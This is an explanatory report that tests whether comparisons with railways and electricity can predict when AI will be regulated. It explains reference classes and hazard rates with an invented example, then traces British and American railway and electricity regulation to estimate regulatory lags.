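# How well comparisons with electricity, railways and the internet predict when technologies are regulated

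## Forecasting regulation by comparison with earlier technologies

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and many people now group artificial intelligence (AI) with them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has compared AI's impact to that of electricity a century ago, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has compared it to both electricity and fire.

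Forecasters often reason that if AI is like electricity, governments will probably take about as long to regulate it as they took to regulate electricity. The New York Times made roughly this argument about the United States in 2023. To predict a year this way, a forecaster has to decide which technologies to compare, when to start counting for each one, and what sort of event ends the count.

### Which technologies belong in the comparison

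The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s and gave it three criteria. The technology spreads to most sectors, it improves over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and it leads other industries to invent products and ways of working that depend on it. Much of the gain in productivity comes from these inventions. Electric motors, for instance, raised factories' productivity much more once owners had rearranged the buildings around them.

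The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) applied these criteria to AI in a report written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. It found a strong case that AI was pervasive, since farms, factories, banks and hospitals were already using it, and that it was improving. On innovation, the council conceded that AI was too new for proof and relied on productivity forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte, which are weak support. In 2025 the OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* drew on better evidence, reviewing early data on systems that produce text, images and code. It concluded that they appear to meet all three criteria, even if the productivity gains take time to show.

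There is less agreement about which historical technologies count as general-purpose. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet, but not railways. One can treat railways as an application of steam, and the economist Carlota Perez puts steam power and railways in a single cluster. By contrast, one tally found 28 technologies that at least one scholar has called general-purpose, and a few authors include bronze and the domestication of livestock. This report still includes railways, mostly because people often compare AI with them and because their regulation has a long, well-documented history.

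The council concluded from that history that government's role grows as such a technology spreads. Early on, officials rely on self-regulation and other flexible tools. Then accidents and abuses accumulate, a few companies gain a great deal of power, and the public comes to depend on the technology much as it depends on a utility. Binding laws follow gradually, as Dutch rules for cars did: a speed limit in towns in 1957, one on motorways in 1974, compulsory front seatbelts in 1975, regular roadworthiness tests for all vehicles in 1982, and compulsory seatbelts for the remaining passengers only in 1992.

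The council put no dates on the general pattern, declined to fix start and end points for the technologies it studied, and warned against extrapolating in a straight line from the past. Its finding therefore supports a forecast that government involvement will increase as AI spreads, but not a forecast for a particular year.

### From a likeness to a date

To forecast regulation by analogy, a forecaster chooses past cases, a start date for each, and the event that will count as regulation. The forecaster then calculates the lag between the start date and that event, and adjusts for differences between the new case and the old ones.

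People mostly make such comparisons without any procedure. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether using one improves forecasts. In the procedure, as the working-paper version describes it, experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the new case, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast from those ratings. The test asked experts to predict what the parties would decide in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, barely better than chance. With the procedure, 46% of forecasts were right, rising to 60% among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

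Green and Armstrong's results are decent evidence for using analogies systematically, but they apply only partly to the timing of laws. Green and Armstrong asked what people would decide, which is easier to match across cases than the year a legislature will act. Their best result also came from people who had lived through the closest analogy, and nobody alive has direct experience of the railway laws of the 1840s.

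The start date is hard to choose because one could count from a technology's invention, its first sale or its mass adoption. As of December 2026, AI is seventy years old if counted from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, but four if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A workable convention is to count from the first regular service that a company sold to the public. Its date is usually recorded, and it is roughly when people outside the laboratory begin to bear the risks.

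Then there is the event that stops the clock. "Regulation" can mean one safety rule or a whole code with an agency behind it, and the two may arrive decades apart. It helps to date three stages separately:

- The *first dedicated law* is the first national statute written for the technology that places duties on those who make or run it.
- A *standing regulator* is a permanent public body with legal power to inspect, license or set rules for the technology.
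- A *full national regime* exists when national rules cover the industry's main activities and a standing regulator enforces them.

A statute that only shields companies from liability is not a first dedicated law under this definition, because it removes duties instead of adding them, so it needs a separate entry. The *regulatory lag* is the number of years between the start date and one of the three stages, and it means little unless the stage is specified. Even one statute can have several dates. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but central duties for many high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*).

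Liu, who writes about robots that run on general AI models, instead measures lag from a measurable change in deployment until institutions change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, or start to deliver funded help to the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. A competition inquiry would therefore end the lag by Liu's measure even if none of the three stages above had been reached. Liu also separates the time it takes to see a technology's effects from the time it takes to respond to them. A lag counted from the first sale combines the two, so it cannot distinguish a government that cannot yet see a problem from one that sees it and does nothing.

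Dating regulation by new statutes and agencies leaves out much of the control that already exists. Courts can make a company pay for injuries under ordinary liability law, cities can write their own rules, and a fire insurer can refuse to cover a building whose wiring doesn't meet its standard. Older statutes often cover new technologies too. In 1921 the Dutch supreme court ruled that electricity could be stolen even though it is not a physical object, so the existing law of theft applied without new legislation.

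Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues that this informal governance has become the norm in the United States. Congress rarely passes technology bills, and codes of conduct, technical standards, agency guidance and lawsuits after the fact fill the gap. A forecaster who counts only statutes would miss these measures. Thierer concedes, however, that such "soft law" lacks the enforceability of hard law, which seems reason enough to acknowledge it but leave it out of the count. Thierer also cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its federal regulations, so the date of a first law does not show whether that law still fits.

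The last step, adjusting for differences, is the least rigorous. The Dutch council names several to consider. British governments of the steam age left industry largely alone, whereas citizens and campaign groups today organise easily and expect protection, which suggests a shorter lag for AI. But AI also emerged at a time of resistance to strong state direction of the economy, and many of its problems need international agreement, which suggests a longer one. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* adds the speed at which technology spreads. The spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, which gave regulators time to catch up that they do not have with AI. Forecasters cannot work out from these differences how many years to add or subtract, so they can easily adjust towards the answer they already favoured.

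### Five invented technologies

Once the lags are known, the arithmetic is simple, but there are a few ways to get it wrong. Suppose there are five hypothetical technologies.

| Technology | Years from first public sale to first dedicated law |
|---|---|
| A | 5 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 20 |
| D | 40 |
| E | no law yet after 30 years |

The five technologies are the *reference class*, the set of past cases the forecaster compares with a new one. The *base rate* is how often, or how soon, the outcome occurred in that class. One of the five had its law within ten years, so the ten-year base rate is 20%. Three had theirs within twenty-five years, so the twenty-five-year base rate is 60%.

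E is a *censored case* because the event has not happened yet, so its lag is known only to exceed thirty years. Leaving E out makes regulation look faster than it was. The four completed lags average about 19 years. Counting E at its minimum of thirty raises the average above 21, and the true figure can only be higher. The median, 20 years, is safer here because E will be above it however long its lag turns out to be.

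The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The estimate here is the number of laws divided by the total years the technologies spent waiting (5 + 12 + 20 + 40 + 30 = 107), which is 4 / 107, or about 3.7% a year. (Without E it would be 4 / 77, about 5.2%.) A steady hazard of 3.7% implies a roughly 32% chance of a law in the first ten years, but only one of the five made-up technologies (20%) got one that soon. The estimated hazard was about 2% a year in the first decade, 6% in the second and 3% after that, though with five cases, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

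The hazard rate can also be used for a technology that is already on the market. Suppose a technology has been on sale for six years without a law. Technology A is no longer much use for the forecast, because its law came in year five. Of the other four, only B got a law in the ten years after year six, so the chance of a law in the next decade is one in four.

Suppose that A and B had caused deadly public accidents early on and the rest had not. If the forecaster expects the new technology to do the same, the sensible reference class may be just A and B, and the average lag drops to eight and a half years. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, the classes give different answers, and the forecaster cannot tell from the numbers alone which class is right. The problem is harder with three real histories than with these five invented ones.

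### Why people expect the law to come late

The Collingridge dilemma is the older of two ideas from the study of technology that lie behind most expectations of delay. David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, a government could change its course easily, but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology. The architecture of the internet is a common example. Engineers designed it for openness, its security weaknesses became obvious after much of the world had come to rely on it, and a thorough repair would mean rebuilding large parts of it.

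As a forecast, Collingridge's dilemma implies that laws will be late or weak. Taken literally, it implies that effective control never comes, which is wrong. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety rules, control often lags and then catches up. The United States had millions of polluting cars on the road before it reduced their emissions. Tighter controls cut estimated yearly deaths from American coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, long after the industry was entrenched. Collingridge also drew his cases mainly from the 1960s and 1970s and considered nuclear power the worst of them, yet outside Chernobyl, civilian reactors have killed very few members of the public.

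The same article does give a reason to expect trouble with AI, since it counts risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that societies have found hardest to manage. This nearly describes a general-purpose technology, and would suggest longer regulatory lags for AI than for, say, a new industrial chemical whose toxicity a laboratory can measure.

People cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason both to hold back and to hurry. Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge instead wanted governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices they could correct later, such as many small installations over a few enormous ones. Genus and Stirling complain that recent authors cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments.

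The *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. Thierer quotes Michael Huerta, then head of the US aviation regulator, who said in 2016 that innovation moves "at the speed of imagination" and government at the speed of government. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), the pacing problem makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, and generative AI is an example of the pacing problem because many risks became known only after companies had deployed their systems widely.

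The two explanations lead to different forecasts of when regulation will come. If lawmakers are late because they don't know the harms, a technology that reaches hundreds of millions of people quickly should reveal its harms quickly, and the lag in years should shrink. If they are late because legislatures are slow, the lag stays about the same, and a fast-spreading technology will be far more entrenched when the law arrives. Railways and electricity are poor tests of this, because both needed decades of laying track and cable to reach most of the public.

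### Forecasting and recommending

Writers also use these histories to argue about what governments should do. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in 2024, argued that the regulators of steam and electricity "didn't rush". He said they waited until the dangers of specific applications became visible, and that in the meantime the technologies raised productivity, incomes and life expectancy. He concluded that governments should "let AI flourish" and enforce their existing rules on safety and discrimination whether or not a task involves AI.

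The forecast that AI regulation will come late needs less support than the recommendation that it should. The forecast requires that earlier technologies were regulated late and that AI resembles them in whatever drove the timing. The recommendation also requires that the waiting itself produced the gains, that the gains outweighed the injuries people suffered in the meantime, and that AI's harms are as easy to spot and repair as those of a steam engine. Williamson asserts that waiting led to the gains but does not show it. The Dutch council drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same record, that early trains were dangerous and filthy and that rules and standards made people more willing to travel on them.

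The historical premise is also ambiguous. Williamson writes that steam, electricity and computing "were not regulated (though some applications were)". Late in the nineteenth century, after loose and crowded wires had electrocuted people in cities, regulations made private utilities responsible for the safety of their networks. Williamson's claim is false if those rules count as regulating electricity itself, and true if they count as regulating an application of it. Under the three stages above, the answer would depend on whether a national statute imposed the duty.

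Recommendations can also make forecasts less reliable by changing what legislatures do. If a legislature follows Williamson's advice and waits, a prediction of late regulation comes true partly because people believed the history behind it. The same prediction fails if legislators, like the Dutch council, regard the light regulation of the internet as a mistake and try to regulate AI sooner.

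## Railways in Britain and the United States

Companies in both Britain and the United States began running regular passenger trains in 1830. Parliament passed a general law regulating railways ten years later, while Congress took fifty-seven years. On those figures, the timing of regulation in one country would have been a poor guide to its timing in the other, even for the same technology. Part of that gap is real, but part arises because state legislatures did the early regulating in the United States.

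### Acts and charters before the first train

A British company needed a private Act, a statute applying to it alone, before it could build a line. Committees of MPs examined each proposal and the objections to it. The promoters of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway lost their first bill in 1825 because their surveys were inaccurate, and won their Act on 5 May 1826, according to The Gazette's *The opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*. *The Growth and Impact of Railways*, on the history site The Peel Web, adds that supporters and opponents had plenty of scope for bribery.

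These Acts imposed rules as well as granting permissions. The *Railway Regulation Act 1844* refers to tolls and fares "limited by the Act or Acts relating to the said railway", so Parliament was already capping prices company by company. Some private Acts also required companies to let neighbouring landowners connect branch lines.

American states used corporate charters in much the same way. Kanazawa and Noll (1994), in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, report that before the Civil War a charter often specified a railroad's routes and prices. But charters were harder to revise than Acts of Parliament, because the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1819, in a case about Dartmouth College, that a charter was a contract. A state could generally lower a railroad's prices later only if it had reserved the right to do so, as Iowa did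 in its 1857 constitution.

Private Acts and charters do not count as a first dedicated law here, because each bound a single company. If they did, Britain's regulatory lag would be negative, since the Liverpool and Manchester Railway got its Act four years before it opened.

### Britain's first general laws

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. It was the first railway to rely entirely on steam and run a scheduled passenger service, and Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), dates commercial passenger travel from that day. During a stop for water that day, William Huskisson, the MP for Liverpool, climbed down to shake hands with the Duke of Wellington, the prime minister. The locomotive Rocket, approaching on the other track, crushed Huskisson's leg, and he died that evening. He had once been president of the Board of Trade, the government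 department that would later inspect the railways. Despite such a conspicuous accident, Parliament took almost ten more years to pass a railway safety law.

Parliament did pass one railway statute in the meantime. In 1838, when British railways carried about five and a half million passengers, it required them to carry the Royal Mail. Read literally, the definition of a first dedicated law covers that statute, which would cut the British lag to eight years. But the statute was meant to serve the Post Office, so 1840 seems the better date.

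The *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, passed "for the Safety of the public", became law on 10 August. A company had to give the Board of Trade a month's written notice before opening a line. When the Board asked, the company also had to report its traffic, its charges and every accident that injured someone. The Board could send inspectors to enter and examine any railway, but nobody who had been a railway director or officer within the past year could become an inspector. A company that opened a line without notice or wilfully withheld reports had to pay £20 a day, which the government could recover in court. The Act also let the Board strike down company byelaws and allowed magistrates to jail a drunken engine driver for up to two months.

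However, the Board could not stop a company that had given its month's notice from opening a line, even one the inspector thought dangerous. Parliament changed this with the *Railway Regulation Act, 1842*. If an inspector reported that unfinished works or inadequate staffing would endanger passengers, the Board could postpone the opening by up to a month, and could do so again after each further inspection. A company that opened anyway forfeited £20 a day.

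The 1844 Act turned to prices and service. New railway companies, and existing ones that asked Parliament for extra powers, had to run at least one cheap train each way every weekday. The train had to average at least 12 miles an hour including stops, and give third-class passengers a seat and shelter from the weather for no more than a penny a mile. The Board of Trade approved the timetable. When a company broke this or any other railway law, the Board could refer the matter to the attorney general, who then had to sue.

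Under the same Act, about twenty-one years after Parliament authorised a new line, the Treasury could cut the line's charges if profits had averaged 10% or more, or could buy the line for twenty-five times its annual profit. Both powers were limited, because the Treasury needed a further Act of Parliament to use them and lines authorised before 1844 were exempt. Parliament took price regulation further in 1854, when, according to the Peel Web, it banned "preferences", meaning different rates for different customers. American farmers spent much of the 1870s and 1880s fighting for a similar rule.

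### What the American states did

Rhode Island's legislature created a board of railroad commissioners on 14 June 1839, fourteen months before the British Act. According to an extract from *The Act to Regulate Commerce and Supplemental Acts*, the board could examine any railroad's transactions, and one of its aims was to secure equal treatment for passengers and freight. *Steam Railroads Transform Connecticut Travel and Commerce* dates Connecticut's General Railroad Commission to 1853. New York also had a commission to investigate railroad operations by 1857, according to the archival database SNAC.

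Kanazawa and Noll, however, describe Illinois, which wrote railroad regulation into its constitution in 1870, as the first state with a permanent economic regulator. Their claim is compatible with the existence of earlier bodies in Rhode Island and New York if "economic" means control over prices, since those bodies mainly conducted investigations.

Railroad prices became the main grievance in the United States because of geography. Several railroads competed with one another and with barges on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi to carry grain between the big cities. But most farm towns had only one railroad and no navigable river, so farmers paid high prices for the short trip to the nearest hub. The price caps in old charters helped little, because railroads' costs fell during the 1860s and left the caps too high. From 1863, Congress and the Supreme Court also moved most lawsuits against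 railroads from local to federal courts, which were usually further away and less sympathetic to farmers.

The Patrons of Husbandry, a farmers' association better known as the Grangers, campaigned for railroad regulation. In 1873 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed "Granger laws", which typically capped fares and freight rates and limited price discrimination. Three of the four states had repealed or greatly weakened theirs by the end of the decade. Minnesota created a board to set maximum rates in 1874, then a year later replaced it with a single commissioner who could only examine the railroads' books and report to the governor. Wisconsin repealed its law in 1876. The movement declined as well, with Iowa going from 806 local Granges per 100,000 farm people in September 1874 to 382 by July 1876.

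Railroads had argued that regulation would stop construction, and some voters seem to have believed them. Illinois citizens voted separately on the articles of their 1870 constitution, so Kanazawa and Noll could compare support for railroad regulation across counties. Rural areas backed it overwhelmingly, but support was significantly weaker in counties that had no railroad yet. The fear appears to have been mistaken, since they found no sign that regulation slowed investment afterwards. Still, the vote suggests that when a technology hasn't reached everyone, some of the people still waiting for it will oppose regulating it.

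The railroads also fought in court, and at first they lost. On 1 March 1877 the Supreme Court decided *Munn v. Illinois*, which concerned grain warehouses, along with a group of railroad cases. Miller explains in *Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa* that the Court held that legislatures could cap the prices of businesses "affected with the public interest", including railroads. The Court also rejected the objection that only Congress may regulate interstate commerce. According to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*, it reasoned that states could act as long as Congress had not.

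In October 1886 the Court changed its mind and ruled that a state could not regulate the price of any part of a journey that crossed state lines. Illinois had prosecuted the Wabash railway for charging more to carry freight to New York from one Illinois town than from another that was 86 miles further away. Illinois could still regulate the price of trips within the state, but no government now regulated the price of sending grain from Illinois to New York.

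### Congress and a commission without teeth

Congress had long been stuck on railway regulation. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts over 150 bills in nearly twenty years. Oxford University Press, in a summary of the Wabash case, attributes the delay to conflicting demands from railroads, big shippers and small shippers.

The Wabash decision can't have started the legislative process, because both houses of Congress had already passed their own bills. Union College's *Interstate Commerce Act, February 4, 1887* records that the Senate passed its bill by 47 votes to 4 in May 1886 and the House passed its version by 192 to 41 in July. Congress legislated less than four months after the decision. The ruling may have pushed the two houses to settle their differences, but scholars disagree about how much it did.

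President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887. Railroads had to charge "reasonable and just" rates for interstate journeys, publish them, and give ten days' notice of any increase. They could no longer offer secret rebates, favour particular customers or towns, or divide traffic among themselves. The Act also restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. It created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission, which could demand documents, testimony and annual reports, and could order a railroad to stop a violation or compensate its victims. If a railroad ignored the order, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it.

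In practice this had little effect. The legal historian James Ely, writing in Kearney, Speta and colleagues' *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, says that federal courts heard the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the commission's findings. In 1897 the Supreme Court also ruled that the commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set a new one. By 1903 the commission was complaining that "such orders as it can make have no binding effect". Ely mostly blames Congress, which seemed content to have satisfied the public and did not try to strengthen the commission for years.

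In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress finally let the Interstate Commerce Commission set maximum rates when a customer complained. A railroad had to obey unless a court intervened.

### Safety on moving trains

Britain's early railway safety laws were mostly about whether a line was fit to open. In June 1889 a collision near Armagh, in Ireland, killed 80 people and injured 260. Within three months Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which let the Board of Trade order changes to how trains ran. The Board could require the block system, which keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, and the interlocking of points and signals so that they cannot contradict each other. It could also require every carriage of a passenger train to have brakes that came on automatically if the connection failed. If a company disobeyed, the Board could apply to the Railway and Canal Commission,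 a separate body, to enforce the order.

Congress then passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. At the time, workers often had to stand between freight cars to join them by hand. From 1898, the Act required interstate railroads to fit couplers that locked on impact and to equip enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control the train. The commission reported violations to federal prosecutors, who could sue for $100 per violation.

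Governments can also loosen regulation. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with customers, although the commission could still step in where one railroad dominated a market. Close federal control of rates had lasted seventy-four years, slightly less than the time railroads had operated before it began. In the mid-1990s Congress abolished the commission and passed its few remaining powers over railroads to a new Surface Transportation Board.

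### Why one country began with safety and the other with prices

The most likely explanation is that each legislature added the kind of regulation its country lacked. Parliament had been capping charges in private Acts since before the first trains ran, but it had no inspectors. In the United States, several states had railroad commissions by the 1850s, and a state could inspect track inside its own borders. After the Wabash decision, no state could regulate the price of an interstate journey, so that was left to Congress. The legislatures also faced different pressures, because American farmers had organised around freight rates.

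This account doesn't fully fit Britain, where early regulation covered more than safety. The 1840 Act also made companies report their charges, and Parliament was regulating fares within four years. The account also doesn't explain why Congress took until 1893 to deal with couplers, since freight cars had been crossing state lines for decades.

Historians also dispute whom the 1887 Act was meant to help. The traditional view is that it protected farmers from monopolies. Revisionists argue that it benefited the big railroads by helping them stop undercutting one another. A later compromise view is that some shippers and some railroads both gained. The Act banned railroads from dividing traffic among themselves, which counts against the simplest revisionist account. But if the revisionists are even partly right, the timing of the law depended on when competition began to hurt the railroads,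 as well as on when the public would no longer tolerate their conduct.

### What a count of federal laws leaves out

Counting only regulation by Congress makes American railroads appear unregulated for fifty-seven years. The US National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* comes close to doing this when it describes the railroads after the Civil War as "entirely unregulated", though it then discusses the state laws of the 1870s. Ely, by contrast, writes that states had regulated railroads "from the time of their origin".

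If state laws count, the American lag falls from fifty-seven years to nine, ending with Rhode Island's board of 1839, and is almost the same as Britain's ten. But nine years is too low, because Rhode Island is tiny and most Americans had no such board in 1839. Counting to the Granger laws of 1873, which actually set prices in large farming states, gives forty-three years. The national figure is the right one for predicting what Congress will do, but it is little help in predicting how long companies in a federal country will operate without rules.

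### One law, three start dates

The choice of start date can matter as much as the choice of law. The table shows the number of years from three reasonable start dates to the Interstate Commerce Act. Because there is only one law, the hazard rate is one divided by that number of years, and the last column assumes that the rate stays constant.

| Start date | Years to 1887 | Hazard rate | Implied chance of a law within ten years |
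|---|---|---|---|
| 1825: Stockton and Darlington line opens in England | 62 | 1.6% a year | 15% |
| 1830: first regular passenger services in the United States | 57 | 1.8% a year | 16% |
| 1869: transcontinental line completed | 18 | 5.6% a year | 44% |

A forecaster who applied these lags to AI, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would expect a comparable federal law in 2084, 2079 or 2040.

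The choice between 1825 and 1830 as the starting date makes little difference. The Stockton and Darlington Railway in England carried passengers on its opening run in 1825, but Americans did not yet have a passenger railway at home. In May 1830 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad began regular passenger service with horse-drawn carriages, and on Christmas Day a line out of Charleston, South Carolina, began regular steam service.

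The argument for counting from 1869 is that a national law needs a national industry. The United States had only a few miles of track in 1830, and the abuses that Congress eventually addressed required long interstate routes. But railroads had crossed state lines well before 1869, and farmers' complaints were already affecting state politics by the late 1850s. A more serious problem is that 1869 looks like a natural starting point because we know what followed, and nobody can identify the equivalent moment for a technology that is still spreading. Counting from the first regular public service gives a longer and perhaps less meaningful lag, but a forecaster can apply the same rule to a new technology without knowing how it will develop.

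### The lags

The count starts in 1830 for both countries, and the first two stages are easy to date. Britain's first dedicated law, the 1840 Act, also gave the Board of Trade its inspectors, whose work the ORR continues today. In the United States, the 1887 Act created the duties and the commission. The commission was weak, but it counts as a standing regulator because it could demand records and testimony.

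The date of a full national regime is a matter of judgement. For Britain, 1889 seems the better choice, because until then the Board of Trade could not order a company to change its signals or brakes, and running trains is surely one of a railway's main activities. One could instead choose 1844, by which time Parliament had legislated on safety, fares and service, which would make the lag fourteen years. For the United States, 1887 is too early because the commission could not yet enforce its decisions on prices. The better date is 1906, the first year in which it could, when federal safety rules were already in place.

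| Stage | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated law | 1840 (10 years) | 1887 (57 years) |
| Standing regulator | 1840 (10 years) | 1887 (57 years) |
| Full national regime | 1889 (59 years) | 1906 (76 years) |

Britain and the United States reached the first two stages of regulation forty-seven years apart, but the third only seventeen years apart. Britain's full regime came about half a century after its law of 1840, so even in Britain that law would have been a poor guide to when it would arrive.

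## Electricity, from wiring rules to national regulators

Thomas Edison's companies began selling electricity from central power stations in 1882. His London company opened a small station at Holborn Viaduct in January, and his New York company started up the Pearl Street station, in lower Manhattan, in September. An arc-lighting company in San Francisco already had customers in 1879, and the English town of Godalming had a public supply in 1881, but counting from either date instead of 1882 would lengthen the lags by at most three years.

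Private companies and engineers wrote the first rules for electricity, some before the Pearl Street power station opened. National regulators with real power over the whole industry came four or five decades later.

### Insurers and engineers

In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, published rules for installing electric wiring. The rules were not legally binding, but insurers charged lower premiums for buildings that complied and used approved equipment.

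British insurers acted at almost the same time. The Phoenix Fire Office published wiring rules in February 1882. In May the Society of Telegraph Engineers, a professional body, appointed a committee to look into fires caused by bad electric lighting, and within six weeks it had 19 rules, three of them on danger to people. *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, published by the society's modern successor, the IET, says that insurers and consulting engineers preferred their own versions. By 1899 there were at least 26 competing sets, and an electrician wiring one house might have to satisfy both the supply company and the owner's insurer. By 1916 over 50 insurers had accepted the society's rules. Building regulations in England and Wales did not make people who design or install home wiring legally responsible for guarding against fire and injury until 2005.

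American insurers agreed on a single code sooner. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 set requirements for wiring and equipment used for light, heat and power. Delegates from several associations, including the American Institute of Architects and the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, had voted unanimously to recommend it to their members. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation that served the insurers, published a list of approved devices and fittings in 1898. The code bound people mainly through their insurance until state and city governments wrote it into law.

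None of these rules counts as a first dedicated law, because no legislature passed them and no public body enforced them. They are a good example of the soft law that Thierer describes, although an insurer that can raise premiums has more leverage than a body that issues a voluntary code of conduct. If a forecaster instead used the first safety rules for electricians as the measure, the date would be 1881 or 1882 and the lag would be about zero.

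### Parliament legislates in the first year

In Britain, the Electric Lighting Act became law on 18 August 1882, while Pearl Street was still under construction. It allowed councils, companies and individuals to apply to the Board of Trade, which already inspected railways, for powers to supply electricity in a particular area. A licence lasted up to seven years and needed the local council's consent. A provisional order could last longer, but Parliament had to confirm it. The Board of Trade also issued 14 rules for applicants in August.

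The Act bound only suppliers who obtained these powers, but a company needed them to dig up the streets for its cables. In return it had to publish accounts, charge no more than the agreed prices and get the council's consent before running wires overhead. After 21 years the council could buy the business for the value of its equipment, with nothing added for future profits.

Parliament regulated electricity early, without waiting for a disaster, partly because ministers thought it had regulated earlier utilities badly. In the Lords debate of 3 August, recorded in Hansard, the official report of Parliament, Lord Sudeley argued for the government that gas and water companies had shown how quickly a monopoly could grow against the public interest. The lord chancellor spoke of the "fatal errors" made with gas and water. Sudeley also wanted to avoid repeating the experience of the railways, where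 the Board of Trade's duty was "to criticize with no power to correct". The British lag for electricity was therefore not independent of the lag for railways.

The purchase clause was the controversial part. The bill before the Lords gave companies only 15 years before they could be bought out, and Lord Salisbury complained that they would carry all the risk while the public took the profits. The lord chancellor replied that the companies had accepted the terms, and that one of them was ready to make as many as 95 applications. The Lords then lengthened the period to 21 years.

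The Board granted 69 orders in 1883, four in 1884, and one in the next four years. In 1888 Parliament doubled the time before councils could buy out an electricity company, from 21 years to 42, and made them pay its value as a working business instead of its scrap value. The Board granted 74 orders in 1890.

Many people at the time blamed the purchase clause for the slump, and some historians still do. The business historian Leslie Hannah disagrees, arguing that 21 years would have seemed "an eternity to most investors". The economists William Kennedy and Robert Delargy blame a stock market bubble in electricity shares that burst after 1882. The timing fits both explanations, since the bubble and the Act both came in 1882. In any case, Parliament had faced the Collingridge dilemma and regulated early, and it had to rewrite a central term of the law within six years.

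### New York's buried wires

New York State legislated almost as early but had trouble getting companies to obey. In June 1884 the legislature ordered companies to put all telegraph, telephone and electric light wires underground in cities of 500,000 or more, according to the New York Court of Common Pleas. A year later the legislature created a board to enforce the order. The board had three commissioners and had to move the wires underground "wherever practical", according to *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, a lighting company's lawsuit against New York City's mayor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *People ex Rel. New York Electric Lines Company v. Squire* (1892) adds that companies had to file their plans with the board before building conduits and, from 1886, had to pay the board's salaries and expenses.

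Many of the overhead wires were still up in October 1889, when a live wire killed John Feeks, a telegraph company's lineman, in front of a crowd in Manhattan. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Wire Slaughter". The city began cutting down dangerous wires after it overcame the companies' court injunctions. Most of the city's electricity supply was off for part of that winter, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year mostly by candle and gas light.

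The statute was already five years old when Feeks died in 1889, and his death changed only how strictly the city enforced it. A forecaster dating the response to electrocutions would get 1884 by using the year the statute passed, and 1889 by using the year enforcement tightened.

### From city franchises to state commissions

At first, American cities regulated electricity prices and competition. Early power stations used direct current, which lost so much voltage over distance that a station could serve only the area around it. Companies also needed permission to use the streets. Cities therefore granted them franchises, which were contracts to supply an area for a fixed number of years.

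Alternating current made that arrangement awkward, because transformers could raise the voltage to send power over long distances and lower it again for the customer. By 1917, according to *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012), the most economical power station produced enough electricity for about a third of the population of an average state. A company with one large station might have to deal with dozens of city governments.

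States began to take over regulation by creating public utility commissions, which could regulate the prices and service of private electricity companies. Massachusetts created the first in 1887, but gave it limited powers. New York followed in 1905, Wisconsin and Georgia in 1907, and Vermont, Michigan and New Jersey over the next three years. Another 22 states created commissions between 1911 and 1915. Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, counts nearly thirty new commissions between 1907 and 1922.

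### Why some states moved first

Economists have argued since the 1970s about why states created these commissions. One account is that states wanted to protect customers. In this account, competing companies dug up the same streets and fought price wars until one won and raised its prices, so the public was better off with a single regulated supplier.

The capture account is that electricity companies wanted state regulation because city governments were tougher on them. In 1898 Samuel Insull, president of Chicago Edison, urged the industry's trade association to support state regulation, at a time when many cities were considering running their own power stations. The economist Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that states with lower electricity prices adopted commissions earlier, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. This is what one would expect if companies with low earnings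 used the state to raise them.

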